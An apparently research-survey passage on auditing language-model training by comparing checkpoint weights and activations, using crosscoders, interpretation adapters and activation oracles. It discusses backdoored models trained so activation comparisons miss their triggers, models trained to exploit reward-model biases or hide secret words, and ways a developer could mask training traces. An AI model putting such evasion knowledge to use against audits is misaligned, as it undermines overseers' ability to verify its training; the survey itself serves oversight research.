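An auditor who has the right base model can subtract its weights from the later model's. The difference is the net effect of every training step between the two. It has one number for every weight, so nobody can read it directly. Researchers summarize it with a few measurements and look for values typical of one kind of training.

Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each layer typically has seven large matrices, four for attention and three for the network of hidden units. A matrix turns an input list of numbers into an output list. Researchers usually measure the change in each matrix between checkpoints separately and then average the results.

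### Measuring the change in one matrix

Suppose that W₀ is a matrix in the base model and ΔW is its weight difference:

```
        8   0   0               0   0.3   0
W₀  =   0   4   0       ΔW  =   0   0     0
        0   0   1               0   0     0.4
```

W₀ multiplies the first input by 8, the second by 4 and the third by 1, and sends each to the matching output. A calculation called singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix in a similar form. It finds a set of input patterns, pairs each with an output pattern, and gives each pair a strength, called a singular value. The pairs with the largest singular values are the matrix's main directions.

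| Measurement | Calculation | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Square every entry of ΔW, add the squares and take the square root | √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 |
| Relative norm | Divide by the norm of W₀, which is √(8² + 4² + 1²) = 9 | 5.6% |
| Sparsity | Share of entries that did not change | 7 of 9, or 78% |
| Rank | Number of singular values of ΔW above zero | 2 (they are 0.4 and 0.3) |
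| Effective rank | 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …), where each p is one singular value's share of the squared norm | 1 / (0.64² + 0.36²) = 1.85 |

The effective rank estimates how many directions share most of the change. This formula comes from *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing language model. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) uses an entropy-based formula instead, which gives 1.98 for the same ΔW. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

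Of the two changed entries, the 0.4 is on the diagonal, so it strengthens an existing pairing and raises the smallest singular value from 1 to 1.4. The 0.3 is off the diagonal and sends some of the second input to the first output. It barely affects the other singular values, which go from 8 to 8.007 and from 4 to 3.996.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, make the same distinction for real matrices by rewriting the difference in terms of the base matrix's own patterns:

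P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀

The columns of U₀ are the output patterns, and the columns of V₀ are the input patterns. The diagonal entries of P are changes in the strength of existing pairings, and the off-diagonal entries are new mixtures of them. If a matrix isn't square, the difference may have a third part, which uses patterns that the base matrix didn't use.

In the example, the diagonal accounts for 64% of the squared norm. A random change to a large matrix would put much less there. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, the share would be about 0.1%, because only 1,000 of the million entries are on the diagonal. Training can therefore leave the singular values almost intact even if nothing in the method protects them.

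### Reinforcement learning changes fewer stored weights

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after training. Reinforcement learning and preference optimization left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6–15% unchanged. The pattern held for seven algorithms, including DPO and GRPO, and for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without SFT. In that model, 86% of the weights did not change in over 8,000 steps.

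The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices, and the differences had over 99% of the maximum possible rank in the four models checked. A difference can be both sparse and full-rank. If only the diagonal entries of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix change, 99.9% of its entries stay the same, but the difference has rank 1,000.

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object that one fixed tolerance doesn't suit weights of very different sizes. For example, a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged. They checked instead whether the stored value had changed at all. The figures for reinforcement learning fell to 36–92%, but the gap remained:

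| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 2.8% |
| The resulting model | GRPO on mathematics | 53.8% |
| The same model | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, two releases | 36.3% and 38.4% |
| Qwen3 8B base | SFT on mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| The resulting model | GRPO on mathematics and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 14B base | SFT on mathematics | 18.8% |
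| Qwen3 14B base | GRPO on mathematics | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | GRPO on mathematics | 91.7% |

A threshold of 30% would classify all 15 comparisons in the full list correctly, but only three of them involve SFT. With no errors in three cases, the test could still mistake SFT for reinforcement learning up to 63% of the time, at the 95% confidence level.

Mukherjee and colleagues found models that the threshold would misclassify. SFT on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own outputs left only about 7% unchanged. They concluded that sparsity depends mainly on how closely the training data resembles what the model already writes. The penalty for moving away from the starting model had little effect. A GRPO run left 69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty, compared with 68.8% in a run without it.

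### The effect of rounding

Developers usually store and run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. The next number after 1.0 in this format is about 1.0078. If training raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.003, the stored value rounds back to 1.0 and the change is lost. An increase to 1.005 rounds up to 1.0078, so the stored weight changes. The smallest increase that changes the stored value is about 0.004 for a weight of 1.0. This cutoff shrinks roughly in proportion to the weight, to about 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01.

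In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculated how many reinforcement learning steps it takes to change a weight's stored value. At their learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights, a typical step moves a weight by about 0.000003. A weight of 0.01 would need about 13 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. Training software commonly keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, so small steps can add up, but steps in opposite directions cancel.

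In tests on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each training step computed a change to about 99% of the weights, but about 99% of the stored bfloat16 values stayed the same. Most of these values stayed the same because rounding erased the change.

Two other experiments support this explanation. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) repeated its training in a 32-bit format, and the models performed identically but showed no sparsity. *The Path Not Taken* raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared.

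A sparse difference between checkpoints shows that training moved most weights too little for the file format to record, but it doesn't directly identify the algorithm. Reinforcement learning often produces sparse differences because it needs low learning rates; Miahi and Belilovsky's runs became unstable above about 0.000005. But SFT with small updates can also produce them, and reinforcement learning in a 32-bit format may not. A developer could also remove the sparsity by adding slight noise to every weight, probably without much effect on the model's behavior.

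*The Path Not Taken* argues that reinforcement learning tends to change certain weights, and that rounding only amplifies this tendency. It compares five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one attention matrix, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. Training also seemed to change small weights more often, and to change the weights that contribute most to the base matrix's main directions less often.

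Rounding could also explain some of this evidence. It hides small changes to large weights, so even an evenly spread update would seem to favor small weights, and the same ones in every run. When the researchers rotated some matrices without affecting the model's outputs, the overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers. But a rotation also changes which entries are large, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

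Under either explanation, the positions of the changed weights depend heavily on the base model and much less on the data or algorithm. If two developers trained the same base model, one on debate verdicts and the other on an ordinary preference model's scores, the changed positions would probably be similar. The direction of the changes may be more specific to the training. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of two reinforcement-trained models were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer, meaning the pattern of increases and decreases in one was almost unrelated to the pattern in the other.

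### Changes to the main directions

Singular values combine information from a whole matrix, so they depend less on whether any one weight crossed a rounding cutoff. Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, a follow-up to *The Path Not Taken*, measured how much of a weight difference appears as a change in the base matrix's singular values:

ρ = (norm of the change in the singular values) / (norm of ΔW)

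In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for over 3,000 reinforcement learning steps, ρ was about 2%, compared with about 32% for the preceding SFT stage. Reinforcement learning produced 1.02 to 1.35 times the squared change in singular values expected from a random difference of the same size, depending on the type of matrix, while SFT produced 89 to 1,364 times as much. Reinforcement learning therefore showed no special tendency to protect the singular values, and the gap between the two stages arose because SFT changed them unusually much.

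This gap is much wider than the one in sparsity, but the SFT stage was an extreme example, a distillation of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) into a model with 1.5 billion. Qi and colleagues examined 29 training steps in 12 families of related checkpoints and treated the same distillation as an outlier. When they removed the diagonal part of its difference, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 20.3 points, compared with at most 4.3 points in the other 24 cases where training had clearly improved the score.

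Optimizer settings may also contribute. Qi and colleagues found that large diagonal changes were close to a uniform rescaling of all singular values. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would produce such a rescaling. An auditor who measured a high ρ might be detecting weight decay and a high learning rate.

Qi and colleagues did not find that the diagonal part cleanly separated SFT from reinforcement learning. They also report a cosine similarity above 0.9999 between each matrix's singular values before and after every training step, where 1 means the values stayed in exactly the same proportions. This is compatible with ISO's large gap because the cosine compares the change with the whole base matrix, while ρ compares it with the difference alone. In the worked example above, the cosine is 0.999 even though ρ is 80%.

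The best comparison would apply SFT and reinforcement learning separately to the same base model. The UniReason pair of 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models offers this, but the two groups of researchers who studied it reached opposite conclusions. Qi and colleagues found the two weight differences nearly identical in direction and size. *The Path Not Taken* reports that SFT changed far more weights and rotated the main directions further than reinforcement learning did.

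The likely reason is that they subtracted different models. Qi and colleagues list UniReason's starting point as Qwen3-14B, while *The Path Not Taken* lists Qwen3-14B-Base, the model Alibaba post-trained to produce Qwen3-14B. If UniReason started from the base version, subtracting Qwen3-14B would add the reverse of Alibaba's post-training to both differences, making them large and similar.

The published sizes of the differences fit this explanation. Qi and colleagues measured a relative norm of 8.3% for the reinforcement-trained UniReason model, but only 0.1–0.5% for four other models trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base. The only other value near 8% is for a web-research agent, and the two papers also list different starting points for that model. Independence tests would not detect such a mistake, because both candidates are related to the later model. Subtracting each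 candidate from the later model could reveal it, since the true starting point should usually give a much smaller difference.

### What rank can show

Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank differences after every training method they tried, so rank alone doesn't distinguish SFT from reinforcement learning. Rank counts every direction with a nonzero singular value, however small, including directions that contain only rounding errors.

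The full list of singular values is more informative. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, there is commonly one large singular value, followed by a quick drop and then a long, slow decline. The long tail accounts for most of the squared norm. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that the top direction's share is about 18% in a Qwen model, 13% in a LLaMA model and 9% in a Mistral model.

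Although that one direction is a small part of the difference by size, it seems to account for much of the improvement. In the transfer experiments, applying only the top direction of each matrix, scaled up to the norm of the full difference, gave a score of 81.0 on MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, compared with 76.7 for the full difference. An auditor looking for what a model learned might therefore start with the top direction.

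Rank can also show how the developer set up the training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices for each large one, then adds their product to it. If the thin matrices have an inner dimension of 16, the change cannot have a rank above 16. In *The Weight of Silence*, the weight change from reinforcement learning was the difference between two LoRA adapters of this size, so its rank could be at most 32, but its effective rank averaged 2.5.

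If every difference matrix has about 16 substantial singular values followed by a sharp drop, the developer very probably used LoRA. But LoRA works with both SFT and reinforcement learning, so a low rank is weak evidence about the training objective.

### How far the outputs move

An auditor with both checkpoints can also compare the probabilities they assign to responses. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge:

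KL(new, old) = sum over responses of P_new × log(P_new / P_old)

Suppose a model answers a question with a correct response A 40% of the time, a different correct response B 10% of the time, and a wrong response otherwise. On-policy reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses. If it rewards A and B equally, it would tend to keep their ratio, ending near 80% A and 20% B. The divergence from the original model is then log(2) = 0.69. If SFT used only examples of B, the model could end at 100% B, with a divergence of log(10) = 2.3. Both models would always answer correctly, but the SFT model would have moved much further from the original.

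Shenfeld and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simplified setting and tested it on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. They trained dozens of models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using the same prompts for SFT and GRPO and leaving out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. GRPO improved performance on the new tasks with little loss on unrelated benchmarks, where SFT caused substantial losses.

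To find the cause, they compared four training methods on the science questions. The two on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the others with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. One of them trained only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones. Preference optimization on responses from outside sources behaved like SFT. The source of the training text mattered more than whether the method penalized bad responses.

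A small divergence is evidence of on-policy training, but other kinds of training can also produce it. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a model on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning, it showed the same balance between new learning and forgetting as its teacher. An auditor would also need to know how much the model improved, because very light training of any kind leaves a small divergence.

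The size of a weight difference is a poor predictor of its effect on behavior, and two differences with the same norm can have very different effects. In a small image-classification experiment, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the models forgot, while three measures of weight change explained only 34–58%.

### Recovering data and behaviors

Some methods try to infer what a model learned rather than which algorithm trained it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for newly learned behaviors in the difference between two checkpoints' weights, without access to the training data. An auditor can start with the top singular directions of that difference, each of which pairs an input pattern that the model became more sensitive to with the output that the pattern now produces. The auditor can then run varied text through the model and collect the passages that match the input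 pattern most strongly. If they all concern, say, one company's products, the developer may have trained the model on that subject. The auditor still has to test how the model behaves when the subject comes up.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) try to recover suitable training data from just the original and fine-tuned weights. A text's gradient gives the direction in which training on that text would move the weights, so they search a large public collection for the texts whose gradients best match the observed change. They then train a new model on the selected texts and see how close it comes to the fine-tuned model.

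On AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic, a model trained on randomly chosen texts reached 65% accuracy. Training on the selected texts raised this to 80%, compared with 88% for the real data, which closed about two-thirds of the gap. For a model fine-tuned on web documents, selection reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next token, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data.

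These results show that a weight difference contains a good deal of information about the training data. The method selects the closest matches available, and it worked even when the collection contained none of the real training data, so the selection of a text doesn't show that the developer used it. An auditor can read the output as a description of the kind of data used.

Weight changes can also indicate how much data a developer used for fine-tuning. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) reports that the norm of a LoRA update strongly predicts how many images were used to fine-tune an image generator. A method based on the update's singular values estimated this number with a mean absolute error of 0.36 images. The test set contained over 25,000 checkpoints from more than 2,000 Stable Diffusion adapters.

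That accuracy may not carry over to language models. The norm also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, so the auditor would need reference models trained with similar settings. A developer who doubled the learning rate could make the training set appear to have a different size.

### What more checkpoints add

A single pair of checkpoints shows only the net change. Mukherjee and colleagues followed one reinforcement learning run and found that 72% of the weights never changed, 20% changed and stayed changed, and 8% received updates that canceled out. Someone comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have mistaken the 8% for weights that never changed.

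A series of checkpoints also shows how a measurement depends on the length of training. Miahi and Belilovsky found about 99% of stored weights unchanged after one step and over 98% after eight. In Mukherjee and colleagues' run, the share fell gradually, then leveled off near 80%. The share of unchanged weights therefore means little unless the auditor knows how many steps separate the checkpoints.

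Other properties settle early. *The Path Not Taken* found that the rows and columns with the most changed weights in a matrix at step 240 still had the most at steps 720 and 1,200, though more weights had changed overall. In ISO, ρ stayed near 1.6% across checkpoints taken every 10 updates for 190 updates. If such a measurement jumped partway through a supposedly uniform run, the auditor would have reason to ask whether the developer had switched methods.

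An auditor can use closely spaced checkpoints to put a lower limit on the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that Adam, the standard family of optimizers, can move a weight by at most about 1.41 times the learning rate in one step, under settings common for language models and ignoring weight decay. If a weight moved by 0.0003 between two checkpoints 10 steps apart, the learning rate must have been at least 0.0003 / (10 × 1.41), or about 0.00002, at some point. That is four times the level at which their reinforcement learning runs became unstable, so it would be evidence against a claim that the developer used a similar method in those 10 steps. The auditor would have to allow for rounding errors and trust the stated number of steps.

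### When one difference covers several stages

Auditors will often have only the base model and the final release. Their difference adds up all the stages:

W_final − W_base = (W_SFT − W_base) + (W_final − W_SFT)

In the pipelines that Qi and colleagues studied, the step after SFT was nearly perpendicular to the SFT step and had only 0.004 to 0.17 times the norm of the total change. If SFT has a norm of 1 and reinforcement learning adds a perpendicular change of 0.01, the total is √(1² + 0.01²) = 1.00005. The second stage may have greatly affected the model's behavior, but an auditor could not detect it from the norm of the total change.

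Sparsity disappears in the same way. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 pipeline in the table above, SFT changed 99.4% of the weights, and reinforcement learning then changed about 30%. The combined difference would be almost entirely dense, so the auditor might conclude that the developer had used only SFT. A later stage can also partly undo an earlier one. Qi and colleagues found that in six of 12 cases, the later stage slightly reversed the mixing of directions that SFT had introduced, and that these reversals were unlikely to be due to chance.

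Two stages of reinforcement learning are no easier to separate. ISO studied a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model trained first on spatial reasoning and then on robot control. Both the second stage alone and the two stages combined left the base model's singular values nearly the same but changed its input and output patterns. The combined difference looked like the result of a single run.

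These problems are serious for an auditor checking a claim about debate, because the verdicts would normally enter training during reinforcement learning, the stage that is hardest to see in the total change. The most useful extra file is the checkpoint saved just before that stage, which lets the auditor subtract the earlier training exactly and study only the remaining change.

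## Comparing the internal representations of two checkpoints

The difference between two checkpoints' weights shows which parts of the model changed and by how much, but it rarely shows what the model learned. For example, teaching a model tax law and training it to refuse medical questions could change the same matrix by the same amount. To tell such changes apart, researchers often run both checkpoints on the same text and compare their internal representations.

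As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Unlike the weights, the activations change with the text. Each layer passes its activations to the next, and the last layer's activations determine the next-token probabilities. Some patterns in the activations correspond to recognizable content, such as a topic or a tone. Researchers can use the model's output stage to translate a pattern into words, or they can add the pattern to the activations and see how the model's writing changes.

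An activation difference is the later model's activations minus the base model's, for the same token and layer. Suppose a layer used only three numbers:

| Text | Base model | Later model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report | (4, 1, 0) | (4.1, 1, 2) | (0.1, 0, 2) |
| Football result | (−1, 3, 0) | (−1, 2.9, 2.1) | (0, −0.1, 2.1) |
| Train timetable | (0, −2, 1) | (−0.1, −1.9, 2.9) | (−0.1, 0.1, 1.9) |

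The average difference is (0, 0, 2). Training raised the third number on every text, even though the texts have nothing in common. If the third number is normally high for text about cats, the later model represents something cat-related whatever it reads, which gives an auditor a clue about its training.

### Reading differences on unrelated text

The simplest method uses exactly this kind of average. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call it the Activation Difference Lens. It needs both models and some ordinary web text, but none of the training data:

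1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of web text and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens.
2. Average the differences separately for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average into words. One way is to insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and see which words come out.
4. Add a multiple of the average to the later model's activations while it answers everyday prompts. This is called steering, and it exaggerates the effect of the training.
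5. Give the words and the steered answers to an AI agent, which proposes a description of the training and can test its ideas by prompting both models.

One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. For this model, Step 3 produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the steered model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included a "cozy cat coffee".

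The researchers tested 33 fine-tunes (fine-tuned models) built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, six played a guessing game with a hidden word, and one was the cat lover. Another AI model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5:

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
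| Activation results, no prompting | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No internal access, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 requires only the general subject. For a model trained on documents about why productivity rose at Mercedes, "business strategy" would be enough. The method therefore identified the general subject of nearly every fine-tune, but found substantial detail for fewer than a third.

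Comparing activations can fail when training leaves no trace on ordinary text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) studied backdoored models, which show a hidden behavior only when a prompt contains a trigger. They found that a developer can train such a model so that activation comparisons detect little. Translating the singular directions of the weight difference into words worked better for these models, though that method also has weaknesses.

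An auditor can also misinterpret a real trace of training. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger near the top of its word list, just as highly for the control as for the backdoored model. The high rank therefore showed only that the model had seen the trigger in training. Random variation between training runs can also mislead an auditor. To account for this, *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) repeats the post-training with different random seeds and counts a difference from the base model only if it exceeds the differences between repeats.

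### Learning a shared dictionary of features

An average over unrelated text can miss changes that matter only in certain situations. For example, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may process a train timetable exactly as before. A crosscoder can detect such changes because it breaks activations into many features, each active on only a small share of texts.

In an earlier paper, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A crosscoder is a separate network that they trained on both models' middle-layer activations, using a mixture of web and chat text. For each token, it does the following:

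1. It takes in the activations of both models.
2. It converts them into a short list of active features, each with a strength, from a dictionary of tens of thousands.
3. It reconstructs each model's activations by adding up the active features. A feature has the same strength for both models but a separate direction (a list of numbers) for each.

Training makes the reconstructions as accurate as possible while keeping few features active. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its direction for the base model should shrink to zero. The researchers measured this with a score based on the lengths of the two directions:

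score = ½ × [1 + (chat length − base length) / (the larger of the two)]

Lengths of 2 for chat and 0 for base give a score of 1, and equal lengths give 0.5. The researchers called a feature "chat-only" if its score was at least 0.9. To find out what a feature represents, they looked at the texts where it was strongest.

The original crosscoder design made many features that were already in the base model look new. It kept the number of active features low by penalizing the lengths of their directions, which could cause two errors. If the base model used a concept only weakly, training could reduce the penalty by setting the base direction to zero, which made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The concept would then seem to be missing from the base model. The crosscoder could also represent the same concept differently in the two models. For example, it might use one "polite refusal"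 feature for the chat model but combine "politeness" and "refusal" features for the base model. "Polite refusal" would then look like a product of chat training.

To detect these errors, the researchers calculated what multiple of each supposedly new feature best fitted each model's activations. If the best multiple is 0.9 for the base model and 1.0 for the chat model, the ratio is 0.9 and the feature is present in both. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder had labeled chat-only failed this test.

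The researchers corrected this by dropping the penalty on length and keeping only the strongest features, about 100 per token. Most of the chat-only features found this way passed the test. They saw similar results with Llama 3 chat models and with models trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge. Dictionary size can also produce misleading results. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simulation in which the true shared and exclusive factors were known. A pattern that researchers had attributed to differences between models appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 features for 700 factors, but disappeared when it had 4,096 features for 450 factors.

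The corrected features give a fairly detailed picture of chat training. Some respond to requests for harmful instructions, and others to stereotypes, false statements by the user, questions about the model's own emotions, or a requested response length. About 40% are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

The researchers measured how much of the Gemma chat model's behavior the features explained. They added features to the base model's activations, ran them through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the output probabilities with the chat model's own. Using all the features removed 78% of the KL divergence near the start of a response, but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct held at least as much information about chat behavior as the features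 did. This experiment has no success rate comparable to those above, and no baseline without internal access, because nobody had hidden an objective in Gemma for an auditor to find.

A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an alternative that starts with a dictionary trained on the base model alone. Researchers then continue training the dictionary in stages, varying the model and the data separately, to isolate what the fine-tuning changed. This method requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor often won't have.

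### Training a model to describe the change

With both methods so far, someone has to interpret lists of words or example texts. A third approach trains a language model to write the interpretation.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuned models can be made to describe their own weight changes. They first made thousands of fine-tunes, each of which brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained a single LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that adding it to any of these fine-tunes would make the model correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" Finally, they added the adapter to fine-tunes it had not been trained on and asked the same question.

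They used 4,660 fine-tunes for training and 100 for testing, and repeated the experiment on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5:

| Method | Average scores across the five models |
|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.14–4.82 |
| 20 ordinary questions, without the code | 1.38–2.12 |
| 20 ordinary questions, with the code | 4.62–4.73 |

The adapter did about as well as an investigator who already knew the code. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each fine-tune took about 29 seconds and cost 1.6 cents, so all 4,660 cost about $75.

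In a second task, each fine-tune had learned to write stories about one news event, and an adapter trained on 8,760 of these fine-tunes had to state the headline. The adapter scored 4.22 and 4.56 on two models. A baseline that asked each fine-tune for a story and had another model summarize it scored 3.65 and 4.11, so internal access helped much less when the behavior was easy to see in the outputs.

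The adapters worked only on the kind of question they were trained to answer. The topic adapter scored at most 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter at most 1.22 on topics, where 1 is the lowest possible score. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of the five models. When fine-tuning had changed all the weights instead of adding a LoRA adapter, the average score was 4.58 for a Gemma model but 2.75 for a Qwen model.

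Activation oracles accept a wider range of questions. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) developed them for four models, including Claude Haiku 3.5. An oracle is a copy of the original model, fine-tuned to take activations as part of its prompt. It was trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after a passage from its activations. None of these examples used activations from a fine-tuned model. To use the oracle, an auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt, inserts the resulting activations into the oracle's prompt, and asks a question in plain English. The auditor can also insert activation differences.

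In one test, 20 Gemma models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method with internal access. Karvonen and colleagues also ran two other tests of hidden knowledge. In two of the three tests, the oracle matched or beat the best method without internal access, which had the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is…" as though the user were writing it.

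The oracles often guess wrong, and they give no sign of how confident they are. They may also get the right answer without using the model's hidden knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. For example, if a model has just hinted at something with a trunk and leaves, the oracle could work out "tree" from the hint, as could anyone reading the conversation.

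Karvonen and colleagues ran a test that avoids this problem. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle only the activations from a sentence stating a person's name and asked for details the sentence didn't contain, such as the person's favorite food. Accuracy was about 14% for the three models with public weights, compared with 5% for copies that had no oracle training. The oracles could therefore recover some of the information that fine-tuning had added, but not reliably.

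### Narrow and mixed training data

The main objection to this evidence is that most of the test models were trained on a single narrow subject, whereas real post-training covers conversation, code, mathematics, safety and much else. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict the examples better by representing baking all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text, but representing one subject all the time doesn't improve predictions when the training data is more varied.

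Minder and colleagues tested this explanation in their study of narrow fine-tuning. They replaced the part of the later model's activations that lay along the average difference with the base model's values. The models then predicted their fine-tuning documents less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary web text better. This suggests that the trace is largely a form of overfitting, and that adding unrelated data should weaken it. The available results mostly agree:

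| Training | Ordinary or varied data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False facts, three small models | One-tenth as much as the narrow data | Much weaker traces |
| False facts, three small models | As much as the narrow data | No agent averaged above grade 2 |
| Harmful advice, six models | Half of all the data | Agents averaged about grade 2, using either activation differences or an oracle |
| Secret word, 20 models | 90% of all the data | Oracle named the word 21% of the time |
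| Image tasks in one field, three models | Varied tasks within the field | Faint traces, from which agents sometimes identified the field |
| Developers' own chat training, three models | Broad | No clear trace |

Mixing in other data can also weaken what the model learns, so a fainter trace may partly reflect weaker learning. Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace with the smallest amount of added data, but it also absorbed the false facts less well. Weaker learning doesn't explain the results for harmful advice, where models trained on mixed data had weaker traces but misbehaved nearly as often as those trained only on harmful advice. An auditor who finds no trace therefore can't conclude that the behavior is absent.

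A narrow final stage of training can also hide the broader training before it. When the researchers compared a base model with a chat model that had later been trained on false facts, their agent identified the false facts about as well as before. The difference between the models now included all of the developer's chat training, but the false facts still dominated it. An auditor could therefore identify a small final stage correctly and learn almost nothing about the training that shaped most of the model's behavior.

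The crosscoder results are more encouraging because the chat version of Gemma 2 2B is a publicly released model with ordinary post-training. Broad training evidently leaves interpretable changes, at least when the auditor examines activations on relevant text. But those changes form a long list of separate features, which makes a single objective much harder to infer.

Much of the work from 2026 still uses narrow test cases. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents another way to describe activation differences in words and tests it on secret-word and harmful-advice models. It leaves comparisons of a model before and after safety training to future work. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning. Some studies cover reinforcement learning, including one that used crosscoders to locate tool use learned this way. However,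 *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* describes the findings on reinforcement learning as less settled than those on earlier kinds of post-training. An auditor's success rate on a commercial model is likely to be well below the 91% achieved on narrow fine-tunes.

### Recovering the source of the training signal

These methods can recover topics, preferences, personas and behaviors. None of the experiments above recovered the procedure that produced the training signal, and their grading rarely required it. The top grade required the subject and a clear statement that the training was unsafe for harmful advice, and the game and the secret word for the guessing game. The grading came closest to covering procedure when it included the format of the data, such as a guessing game or instructions about images.

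A correct description of a model's preference may reveal little about its training. The agent concluded that the developer had fine-tuned the cat-loving model on content about cats and pets, but the training data was lists of numbers. The agent still received the top grade because it had identified the preference correctly.

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a result that comes closer to identifying who or what judged a model's responses during training. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model. When they translated the trained model's activations into words, on prompts that brought out this behavior, the words included "reward" and "bias". This is useful evidence about what the model had learned to pursue, but it doesn't identify the source of the judgments, because the researchers had deliberately taught the model to exploit a reward model.

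The same gap would affect an audit of a claim that a model was trained through debate. For the model that Kenton and colleagues trained this way, activation differences would probably be related to mathematics and criticism. A developer could produce similar differences by fine-tuning a model on written critiques, without using any debate verdicts.

An auditor could try to adapt Goel and colleagues' approach by training many models on debate verdicts and many others on an ordinary preference model's scores, then training an adapter to tell them apart. Each training run would cost far more than 1.6 cents, because the models would have to generate and judge debates. The adapter might also fail if the developer's version of debate differed from the auditor's, just as the topic adapter failed on news headlines.

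## Behavioral signs of preference optimization

Comparing activations can show what a model learned without showing which judgments it learned from. Preference optimization raises the probability of some responses more than others. Under certain assumptions, an auditor can use these changes in token probabilities to calculate the reward that would have caused them.

### Working backward from probabilities to a reward

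RLHF usually looks for a model that earns a high reward without moving too far from its starting point, with the constant β setting the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about this objective. Of all possible models, the one that does best is

P_new(response) = P_start(response) × exp(r / β) / Z

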